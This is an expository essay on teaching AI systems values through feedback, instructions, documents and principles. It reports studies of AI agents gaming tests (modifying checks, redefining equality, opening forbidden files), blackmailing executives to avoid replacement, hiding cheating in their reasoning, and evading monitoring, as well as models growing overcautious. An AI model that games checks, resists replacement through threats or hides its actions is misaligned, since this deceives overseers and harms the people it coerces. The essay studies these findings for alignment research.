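The speed of learning also depends on what the feedback contains. A score shows how well the learner did, while a criticism can identify what went wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how much of a verbal judgement they keep, from the full text down to a single number.

Scores are least useful when success is rare, as Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it needs about a thousand attempts before the scores can guide it, because every failure gets the same score. A written criticism of the first failure may already help.

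Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, used criticism to improve the instructions in a model's prompt. Their method, also called GEPA, repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts a few tasks with its current instructions.
2. An evaluation program gives each attempt a score and a comment, such as an error message or a list of requirements the answer did not meet.
3. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions.
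4. If the new instructions raise the score on the same tasks, GEPA keeps them and tests them on a larger set.

The researchers compared this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses scores alone. GRPO has a model attempt each task several times, then changes its parameters to make the better attempts more likely. It used 24,000 attempts for each kind of task. The table gives the results for a small model, Qwen3 8B:

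| Task | Before | Scores alone (GRPO) | Criticism (GEPA) | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Protecting privacy | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
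| Other mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better on five of the six tasks, although the difference was tiny on one of them. The privacy task, in which a model gets help from another model while protecting the user's private information, comes closest to teaching a value. GEPA used most of its attempts only to compare sets of instructions by their scores. It learned from the rest, and needed between 79 and 737 of those per task to reach its best result.

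This comparison does not isolate the effect of words, since one method changes the prompt and the other changes the model. In a cleaner test, Song and colleagues used the same training method but gave the model either full criticism or a single sentence stating whether its previous answer was correct. The criticism worked better on logic puzzles and mathematics. In their main results, a model trained on scores alone solved 37% of one type of puzzle at the first attempt, while models trained with criticism solved 80% to 88%. On a mathematics test, the gain was smaller, from 53% to between 55% and 57%.

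The critic in these experiments was about 30 times as large as the learner, so some of the gain may have come from the critic's knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using error messages and other feedback from a programming environment. Their model reassessed its failed attempt with the error message in view, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues' model did with a user's reply. It solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems, compared with 41.2% for a model trained on scores, and matched that model's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts.

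The quality of the criticism matters too. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on scores solved 36.6% of a set of mathematics problems. With comments from a fixed critic it solved 39.6%, and with a critic they had trained to give useful comments it solved 46.6%.

A model can also respond well to criticism without learning anything lasting from it. When Song and colleagues only rewarded a model for its answers before and after criticism, it got better at revising but solved only 35% of the puzzles at the first attempt. To improve first attempts, they had to train the model to produce the revised answer without seeing the criticism, or to predict the criticism. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026), methods like that of Hübotter and colleagues do not guarantee steady improvement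 and can miss the delayed consequences of early decisions. Missing those consequences is a serious drawback if the early decision is irreversible.

Almost all these tasks have answers that a program can check, and the researchers counted attempts rather than harm. For values, a person would often have to provide the criticism. That may still be less work than creating a good score, which usually requires a carefully designed reward function or a detailed rubric, as *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out.

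### Learning the wrong lesson quickly

A sentence of feedback takes seconds to write, far less time than comparing hundreds of pairs of answers. But a learner that can change its behaviour after one sentence can also wrongly apply that sentence everywhere. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RLVF* with 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss."

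The researchers measured how much the feedback changed a model's answers, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model followed the feedback much better than before. With the feedback in its prompt, the model scored 0.68 where the feedback applied. But it also scored 0.50 where the feedback did not apply, even though the prompt included an instruction to use the feedback only where relevant.

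They addressed this by generating examples where the feedback applied and examples where it did not. If the feedback was to answer Python coding questions with code alone, GPT-4 also wrote questions that were only superficially similar, such as one about good C++ libraries. Training changed the model's answers to the relevant questions and preserved its original answers to the others. The score fell to 0.15 where the feedback did not apply, but it also fell, to 0.56, where the feedback did apply. The model was small and is now old, so current models may be better at inferring when feedback applies. They still have to infer it, because few people state the limits of their feedback.

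The feedback itself can also be bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues showed that a fast method can also optimise efficiently for a bad goal. When they rewarded GEPA for making a model worse, it produced an instruction padded with trivia about honey and dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%.

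But a fast learner can also be corrected quickly. When Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour too. A slow learner would have followed the old preferences for longer. Speed is an advantage if corrections arrive before the damage is permanent. A learner can also slow down selectively, as Nguyen and colleagues' ideal learner does when a description is doubtful.

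If a learner concludes too quickly that a harmless action is forbidden, it is unlikely to be corrected, because it stops taking the action and nobody gets a chance to tell it that the action was harmless. The evasiveness of Bai and colleagues' earlier model was excessive caution of this kind. A learner that concludes too quickly that something is safe is more likely to be corrected, but perhaps only after the harm is done.

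## Following an instruction and holding a value

A correction can change what a learner does without changing what it values. Suppose the guide wants the novice to leave a third of the mushrooms in every patch for other people. The novice understands the request if he can explain what to leave and why. He complies if he leaves a third when the guide asks him to. He holds the value if he also leaves some when nobody has mentioned it, including in other woods and when picking strawberries.

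He can understand the rule without complying, for example by explaining it perfectly and then emptying the patch to sell the mushrooms. He can also comply without holding the value, by leaving a third on days when the guide reminds him and taking everything on other days.

The guide can find out whether he understands by asking him questions. Testing whether he complies means making the request when he would rather take everything. Testing whether he holds the value means seeing what he does under the same temptation without a reminder. Even if he leaves mushrooms behind then, it may be only because his basket is full.

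The difference matters for machines because people cannot mention everything they care about each time they ask for something.

### Robots that seem to follow instructions

A learner can appear to comply with words it barely uses. If a robot has only ever practised putting a cup on a saucer, it may carry out "Put the cup on the saucer" correctly whatever it makes of the sentence. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how far a set of training tasks allows this. If K_s is the number of tasks a robot learns in scene s, and K is the total number of tasks, then with equally many demonstrations of each task

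H = Σ_s (K_s / K) · log₂ K_s

H is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which task the robot should do if it can see the scene but not the instruction. If every scene has only one task, H is zero and the robot can ignore the instruction. For LIBERO, an established set of robot tests, H is 0.88 bits, equivalent to fewer than two equally likely tasks per scene. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six kinds of scene, and its H is 3.78 bits, equivalent to about 14 equally likely tasks.

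Guo and colleagues trained nine robot-control models on these tasks, then tested them with objects swapped, familiar words combined into new instructions, or both. Their intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object or action, even if it fumbles. On instructions about spatial relations, such as "to the left of", a model called π0 scored 98.2% in familiar layouts and 0% after the objects were swapped. Its successor, π0.5, had the best overall average of the nine, but its score on these spatial instructions still fell from 99.1% to 45.5%. Instructions did help π0.5, which averaged 55.7% over all conditions with them and 12.3% without. But the models seem to have treated a sentence largely as a label for a movement they had practised.

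A better understanding of the scene did not solve the problem. Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images, got 19 out of 20 questions about the objects right. When Guo and colleagues built a robot controller on it, the controller's intent score was 67.9% in familiar layouts and 6.3% after they moved the objects. The part that controlled the robot apparently made little use of what Qwen3-VL-4B could understand. The controller was trained on about 50 demonstrations per task, and the researchers did not test whether training on more varied layouts would help.

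### What children hear and what they see

Psychologists compared how words and conduct influence children long before anyone could make the same comparison with machines. In a typical experiment, a child watches an adult win something in a game and then either give some of it away or keep it all. The adult also talks about giving, sometimes contradicting their own behaviour. The child then plays the game and has the same choice.

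In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (1968), Bryan used this method with 91 children, who saw an adult either donate gift certificates to the needy or refuse. Bryan and Walbek reported further experiments of this kind in *Preaching and Practicing Generosity* (1970). How much the children gave depended mainly on what the adult did and little on what the adult said.

J. Philippe Rushton's 1975 experiment, described in Hot Air's *Raising a moral child* (2014), also looked at what happened later. Rushton gave 140 schoolchildren who won a game tokens that they could keep or share with a child in poverty. Beforehand, the children watched an adult play selfishly or generously and then preach taking, giving or neither. Children who had watched a selfish adult gave less, even when the adult preached generosity. Those who had watched a generous adult gave 85% more than the norm, with or without a sermon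 on giving, and still gave 49% more when the adult preached selfishness.

Two months later, the children played again. Those who had only seen an adult give generously gave 31% more than those who had also heard the adult preach generosity. One possible explanation is that children who give after a lecture can attribute their giving to the lecture, while children who give without one may come to think of themselves as generous.

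The later test comes closer to showing whether a child holds a value, because the adult was no longer setting an example or preaching. But the game was the same and may have reminded the children of the adult, so the result does not show whether they had become more generous in other situations.

What adults tell children can still matter, depending on what they say and whether they act on it. In *Preaching and Practicing*, Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes (1967) varied whether an adult taught a strict or lax standard for rewarding oneself, and whether the adult followed a strict or lax one. Children kept to the strict standard most closely when the adult both taught and followed it. Eisenberg and Geisheker, in *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, found that appeals to empathy made children more generous. So the weak effect of preaching in the earlier experiments may partly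 reflect what the adults said. Not every experiment of this kind finds that example has an effect.

### Telling agents not to cheat

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a file system, allow a closer comparison, because researchers can repeat a task with and without an instruction. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this with programming tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. Each task came with a written specification and tests for checking the program, and they changed the tests to contradict the specification. A program that followed the specification would then fail the tests, so an agent that passed must have cheated.

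Every version of the prompt told agents not to modify the tests. The strictest version also told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape their code to fit it. On short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of tasks with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from more than 85% to 33%. On larger software projects, the strictest prompt reduced cheating much less. GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

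Some agents followed the wording of the ban but defeated its purpose. They left the tests alone but redefined equality so that every comparison came out true. Zhong and colleagues also mention the evaluation group METR's finding that o3 had tampered with the clock used to time its programs.

Agents may have cheated partly because they had no good way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let them hand a faulty task to a human, GPT-5's cheating on the larger projects fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

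More recent agents respond strongly to a reminder in some cases and hardly at all in others. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on tasks in ten categories, including mathematics, creative writing and board games. The tasks make clear that the user expects honest work, but most do not say which shortcuts count as cheating. In one task, a manager wants to assess how well the agent designs proteins, and a leftover log shows where a colleague has saved successful designs. The agent may read the log, but opening the colleague's file counts as cheating.

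Overall rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The researchers then added one of two short reminders to the prompt for four of the agents. The table gives average scores over the ten categories, nearly all of which measure how often the agent tried to cheat:

| Reminder | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% |
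| To submit its own work | 79.6% | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% |
| Not to cheat | 58.9% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% |

GPT-6 Astra almost stopped cheating when told not to, so it could clearly apply the word "cheat" to these situations. Without the reminder, it cheated in nearly half of them. It was like the novice who leaves mushrooms for others only on days when someone asks. Even with the reminder, averages can hide high rates on particular tasks. Fable 5.1 still tried to look at planted proofs in 60% of the mathematics tasks after being told not to cheat, down from 92%.

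A reminder may also work by suggesting that somebody is checking. Phan and colleagues give this as a reason to leave explicit prohibitions out of the standard test, since they may make agents look more honest than they are in ordinary use. But suspicion alone did not seem to make agents behave honestly. They cheated in 74.6% of the attempts in which they suspected a test of their honesty and in 62.3% of the others. This comparison is hard to interpret because finding the planted file could both arouse suspicion and make cheating possible.

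Naming the exact trick in the instruction might help. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tried this in eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, a customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, but can improve its ratings by withholding the link from angry customers. Forbidding the specific trick lowered the average rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. Gaming almost disappeared in a task about recording sales, but the ban made much less difference in programming tasks. As Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out, people using agents in the real world could not write such precise bans because they would not know every trick in advance.

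Much of the cheating continues under milder or more general warnings. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents built machine-learning systems for tasks with planted shortcuts. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the cheating rate from above 50% by about six percentage points. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played puzzle games such as Wordle. All five models cheated less as the instructions became stricter, but none stopped completely, even when the prompt expressly forbade cheating.

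### An agent facing replacement

In a 2025 study by Anthropic, agents disobeyed instructions even when the harm was more obvious than that of cheating on a test. According to VentureBeat, the researchers placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could read company email and act on their own. In the best-known scenario, the agent learns from the emails that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The agent can threaten to reveal the affair unless the executive cancels the plan.

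Without an instruction against it, the blackmail rate reached 96%. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, which repeats the experiment with smaller models, reports that adding instructions such as "do not jeopardize human safety" reduced the rate to 37%. Vague wording cannot explain all of the remaining blackmail, since the added instructions also prohibited using people's personal affairs as leverage.

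The smaller models show how restraint can depend on circumstances. They almost never resorted to blackmail when they faced a threat of shutdown but their goals did not conflict with the company's. When they faced both, they did so in 3% to 28% of cases. With a conflict of goals but no imminent shutdown, a model called Gemma 3 12B considered using the affair in 90% of its responses and decided against it each time, though nobody had told it to hold back. It did resort to blackmail in some cases when it faced both a conflict and an imminent shutdown, so its restraint without the threat did not establish that it had a firm objection to blackmail.

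These situations were invented and designed to leave the agent few other ways to protect itself, so the rates do not predict how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary work. The rates are also out of date for some developers, since several newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never blackmail anyone in these dilemmas, even when told that no human will review their actions. Kutasov and colleagues later found training that nearly eliminated misconduct in such dilemmas.

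### Does understanding supply motivation?

People who think AI will not pursue badly stated goals sometimes argue as follows.

1. A machine that carries out a request in a way nobody wanted, such as a cleaning robot that hides the mess under a rug, has misunderstood the request.
2. Language models understand ordinary requests well, including much of what people leave unsaid.
3. A system that understands a request knows what the person wants.
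4. The system will therefore do what the person wants.

The last step follows only if the system tries to do what it knows people want, and understanding does not guarantee this. A swindler understands what the victim wants and uses that knowledge against them. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century when he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. On this view, a system can know exactly what we mean and use that knowledge to pursue something else. The first step fails too, because the robot with the rug may have understood perfectly well and been trying to get a good score.

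A defender can reply that models get the missing motivation from being trained to follow instructions. This is partly right. One added sentence cut GPT-6 Astra's cheating from 47.4% to 2.8%, which would not have happened if the model had no tendency to do what people ask. The model also already understood the sentence, so nobody had to define cheating for it. But the motivation then comes from training, and how far it extends depends on what the training rewarded.

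An agent that seems to lack motivation is sometimes confused about what people expect. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess experiment in which agents could secretly consult a chess program. The original prompt asked them to show they could beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. When the researchers instead asked about the agents' ability against other players, GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90% of games to 15% and Fable 5.1's from 30% to none. Each condition had only 20 games, so the exact figures are rough, but the wording clearly mattered.

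Confusion does not explain every case. After seven of its designs were rejected in the protein task, Claude Opus 5 went looking for the colleague's files. According to a summary of its reasoning, it concluded that it should not look at or copy them because using them would misrepresent its abilities, but its next command opened the file. We cannot be sure that the written reasoning reflects what led to the action. If it does, the model understood what was wrong with opening the file and opened it anyway.

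Training models to reason better does not reliably make them more faithful to what people want, either. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The trained versions exploited flaws in their instructions 32% to 170% more often. Some of this increase reflects ability, because the earlier versions sometimes didn't get far enough in a task to have a chance to cheat. Still, if understanding were enough to make models faithful, better reasoning should have lowered the rates.

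The clearest conflict between words and motivation arises when the prompt forbids something that training rewards. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes such a test. Four models learned to program by reinforcement learning, with prompts that described three ways to cheat the scoring. Some prompts requested the cheating and others prohibited it. Prohibitions delayed the cheating and made it less common, but all four models learned to cheat. They were much like the children in Rushton's study who saw an adult preach generosity but keep the tokens, except that the models were also rewarded for following the bad example.

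Training under the prohibitions also often led models to hide or disguise the cheating in their written reasoning, which makes it harder for a reader to tell whether a model has accepted a rule or only learned how to talk about it.

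## Training language models on examples, reasons and written principles

To make a model act on a principle that isn't in the prompt, developers have to build the principle into its training. A model learns from answers to imitate, scores on its own answers or text to predict, so someone must first turn the principle into one of these.

### How principles become training data

Suppose the principle is that a model should not help people spy on one another, and a user asks how to secretly read a partner's messages.

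In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of critique and revision, researchers use written principles to produce the training data but don't include them in it. If a model first recommends an app and then declines after criticising its own answer, only the request and the refusal go into training. The learner has to infer the principle from such examples and from scores, so much of the ambiguity of examples remains even though written principles were used to produce them.

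In late 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which brings the learner closer to the text. It is for models that reason in writing before they answer, and it has four steps:

1. A model receives the request together with the relevant part of a written safety policy, and works out how the policy applies before it answers.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the researchers keep the good ones.
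3. The researchers delete the policy from the prompt and train a model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning refers to rules that the prompt no longer contains, so the model has to learn the rules themselves.
4. In reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores the model's answers. The judge does not see the reasoning, because scoring it could encourage the model to write whatever the judge likes and act differently.

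When asked about the partner's messages, such a model might recall that the policy forbids covert surveillance, note that the user wants secrecy, and decline. A person can then read the reasoning and check that the model applied the right rule. This check is less useful if the model does much of its thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

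In document training, the model learns to predict texts about the principle, much as it first learned from the internet, so no request or answer is needed. To train models on Claude's constitution, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write the texts. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It then drafted several documents of each subtype with the constitution in its context, and a fresh copy of Claude edited them. The researchers asked for a range of tones, so some of the documents criticise the constitution. For the principle about spying, one document might be a magazine column about a chatbot that refuses to help a jealous husband.

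### Statements that contradict the examples

A model can learn to predict statements about its behaviour without behaving as they describe. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested this in an especially hard case, where the statements contradicted the pattern in the examples.

They trained Llama-2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, on 24 questions with answers. Answers about objects, such as a broken chair, began with "Sure". Answers about body parts, such as an infected ear, began with "Sorry", because the model was supposed to refuse to give medical advice. The model learned the pattern and applied it to new questions, giving "Sure" a median probability of 89% for questions about objects and 1% for questions about body parts.

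Other copies of the model also trained on statements about things missing from the examples, for instance that the assistant should answer questions about a particular body part. GPT-4 had phrased each kind of statement in 200 ways. Some statements called for advice and others for refusal, so the researchers measured how far the answers moved in the stated direction:

effect = s × (ln odds of "Sure" with the statements − ln odds of "Sure" without them)

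Here s is 1 if the statement calls for advice and −1 if it calls for refusal. The average effect over 20 repetitions was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. Meinke and Evans equate this to raising the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 3%. But an effect of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which raises 1% to just under 2%. On either figure, a model that started at 1% would still refuse nearly every time.

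An ideal learner would trust such statements more once the examples had confirmed some of them. Meinke and Evans tested this by adding 200 correct statements about the body parts and objects in the examples, but the effect was 0.42, no larger than before. They found similarly weak but consistent effects when models predicted the weather or described teachers from different countries. The effect grew surprisingly little between models with 330 million parameters and one with 175 billion. Matching words in the question to words in the statements did not fully explain the effect.

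These models are all old now, and the statements had to compete with examples that directly showed the model what to write. Developers who train on documents normally try to make the documents and examples agree, and they use far more text. The experiment is still a warning to anyone who hasn't noticed that their examples contradict their documents.

### Examples with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in invented dilemmas. Training might have rewarded such conduct by accident, the conduct might have spread from training in other skills, or safety training might not have covered this kind of situation. They came to favour the last explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model worked on its own with tools.

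They think that a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it learned from the internet, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model seems to have treated the scenario partly as a story about another AI.

To reduce misconduct, the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI acting ethically in situations much like the tests. They had Claude invent tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Training on these transcripts reduced average misconduct only from 22% to 15% across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

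They then changed how they produced the transcripts. While the AI was responding, its prompt included an extra instruction, which the researchers removed before training. The best version told it to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. The responses now discussed the ethics of the situation more often, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3%. A token is a word or part of a word, and the table gives the amounts in tokens:

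| What Sonnet 4 trained on | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasons | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one conversation, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting automation act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse. These conversations contain no examples of Claude resisting temptation itself, but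 the model trained on them did as well on the tests as the one trained on 28 times as much material resembling the tests.

Claude also wrote these conversations, in several steps:

1. It divided the constitution into sections and invented situations to which each section applied.
2. It drafted a user's message for each situation, then reviewed and improved the message.
3. It wrote an answer while its prompt encouraged it to follow the constitution.
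4. It reread the conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

When the researchers skipped improving users' messages, misconduct after training was 2%, within the margin of error of the usual result. It was 19% when they skipped the final rewrite of the answers.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are often insufficient, and that a model also needs to learn why some actions are better than others. Their results fit this view but do not isolate the effect of reasons, because the transcripts with reasons are also examples, and the AI behaves differently in them. In a transcript produced without the extra instruction, an AI that assesses damage to boats refuses to sabotage a competitor because this would compromise its integrity and might create new risks. In one produced with the instruction, an AI that could falsify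 performance data also refuses, but it plans to document the problem, object openly to the unfair criterion and go through proper channels. A model could learn from these actions alone that an AI under pressure has honest options.

The number of examples does not explain the difference, because the researchers found similar results when they cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each. To test the effect of the reasons, someone could delete them from the better transcripts, leave the actions unchanged and train another model on the result.

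The advice conversations are stronger evidence for teaching principles, since the model cannot have learned to resist blackmail by copying an AI that resisted it. But training on the answers without the final rewriting lowered misconduct by only three percentage points. Those answers presumably contained plenty of reasons, as advice usually does. If so, giving reasons of some kind was not enough. The benefit depended on something the rewriting added, perhaps better reasons, better recommendations or both.

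Both kinds of training lowered scores on the three tests, so the researchers also ran an older automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best overall, ahead of both models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in models it released. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas. Such training can therefore remove the most visible misconduct and make the remaining problem harder to notice.

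### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues gave the learner the advice in the form of conversations. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. They started with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and trained it on the documents. They then used a small, general set of conversations to teach it to chat.

Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures can't be compared with the earlier fall from 22% to 3%, because they cover only blackmail and come from a model with much less training. In another series, training on more than 300 million tokens of documents and stories reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%, and it was still falling at 350 million. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary internet text or discussed the constitution freely,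 as a student might in a report on a country's constitution.

Part of this effect came from fiction. The researchers generated about 12,000 stories, many of them simply about a difficult conversation with a user. The AI in these stories sets healthy boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm, while the narrator describes its thoughts. Adding the stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories combine demonstration with explanation, because they show both what the character does and why. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature made the difference, and suspect that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

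To test whether the format mattered, researchers turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better, and made up less about it, than models trained on the conversations. On open-ended questions about values, the document-trained models did only slightly better.

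The researchers' explanation is that models get most of their knowledge from documents and learn from conversations mainly how to use it. A model trained on conversations in which an assistant describes an unfamiliar constitution may learn the facts, or it may learn that assistants invent answers to such questions. It may treat the conversations as a child would treat an adult who seems to be making something up. This would also explain why the advantage is greater for knowledge of the constitution than for conduct.

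A model might also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Across the experimental models, those that remembered it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. This is reassuring, but the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved memory and conduct separately. The models also attributed different values to Claude than to themselves. Claude should answer "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" the same way, but even Claude Opus 4.5 did not. This gap suggests that a model can describe the values accurately without fully adopting them.

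Developers usually follow such training with reinforcement learning, which could undo it. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small model. One trained only on general conversations and tool use. The other three trained first on constitutional documents. One of these then trained on the same general material, another on high-quality conversations about avoiding harm, and the third on high-quality conversations about the model's own values. All four then received reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The advantage from the documents and conversations persisted, and the researchers concluded that it combined with the reinforcement learning to produce a better final model. They could not explain why reinforcement learning improved the models' memory of the constitution but not their answers to open-ended questions about it.

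Persistence under rewards for good behaviour is an easier test than persistence under rewards for bad behaviour. The models in the previous section that learned to cheat despite prohibitions were rewarded for cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, and they say developers would also have to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

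Varying the training prompts also helped. The researchers took conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background to the prompt. The tools were of no use for the request, and the user's words stayed the same. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these versions reduced misconduct in the dilemmas faster than training without them. Perhaps a model trained to behave well only in plain conversations can learn to limit good behaviour to them, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right.

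### Rules and explained principles

The people who write a document to guide training data have to decide how much to state rules and how much to explain their purpose.

Askell and Carlsmith, who mostly prefer to explain, acknowledge what this gives up. People can see in advance what a clear rule requires and can easily tell when a model has broken it, and a user will find it harder to talk the model into an exception. They favour rules where mistakes would be very costly, where the model's judgement may not be sound enough, or where the absence of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Their case for explanation elsewhere rests partly on how they think training generalizes:

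1. Training a model in even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader understanding of what it is.
2. Suppose a model learns always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, including when this does the user no good.
3. The model may conclude that it is the kind of entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs.
4. That conclusion could then affect its behaviour in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

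The third step resembles the reasoning of a pragmatic listener, who asks why the speaker chose those words. The model in effect infers why anyone would behave as its training examples do, and an explanation can lead it to a better answer than it would otherwise reach. The behaviour of Anthropic's earlier chatbot, whose evasiveness spread from harmful requests to merely controversial ones, is consistent with the argument. That case shows that a narrow habit can spread, but not that the model formed a view of itself or that an explanation would have prevented the spread.

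A model that relies on judgement can also reason itself into abandoning a principle. Askell and Carlsmith guard against this with their short list of absolute prohibitions and an order of priorities. Claude should prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical judgements, even when it is confident in its reasoning, because its training may have given it mistaken values that it cannot detect. The constitution therefore relies more on rules where an error in judgement would be hardest to correct.

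OpenAI's revised Model Spec starts from rules and leaves room for judgement within them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the Spec's five values rules of action. He contrasts them with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the difference has grown. The Spec still ranks its instructions. Users cannot override those at the top level, but they can explicitly override those at the user level and can override the weakest defaults by implication.

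Yet the revised Spec also discusses at length how to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that only follows instructions literally will fail in unforeseen cases, while one that privately decides what a person "really" wants takes the decision away from them. If a user is about to send an angry email that they may regret, the model can point this out and help them think it over, but it should not treat its prediction that they will change their mind as their decision. The two companies therefore differ more in emphasis than in whether a model should use judgement.

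Mowshowitz makes two criticisms that bear on training. The first is that many of the new worked examples have answers that several considerations all support, so neither a model nor a human reader can learn from them what to do in a hard case. If honesty, kindness and the user's instructions all favour the same answer, the example does not show which should prevail when they conflict. Similarly, when the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, training does not show whether the goal is to get the coin or to reach that end.

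The second criticism is that OpenAI removed guidance such as "love humanity" and "be curious" as a matter of style. How much this matters depends on whether Askell and Carlsmith are right about generalization. If a model builds a general character from the traits it learns, a line about loving humanity could influence many decisions that no rule covers. If it learns each behaviour separately, the line may affect little beyond the model's tone.

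The experiments described so far cannot show whether documents about a constitution work better when the constitution explains its rules. Kutasov and colleagues varied the transcripts, the stories and the format of the documents, but not whether the constitution gave reasons. A direct test would train one model on documents about a list of bare rules and another on documents about the same rules with their reasons, then compare the models in situations the rules don't cover.

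### Later models and other developers

Anthropic has used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues in every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in their tests. But in December 2026, Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

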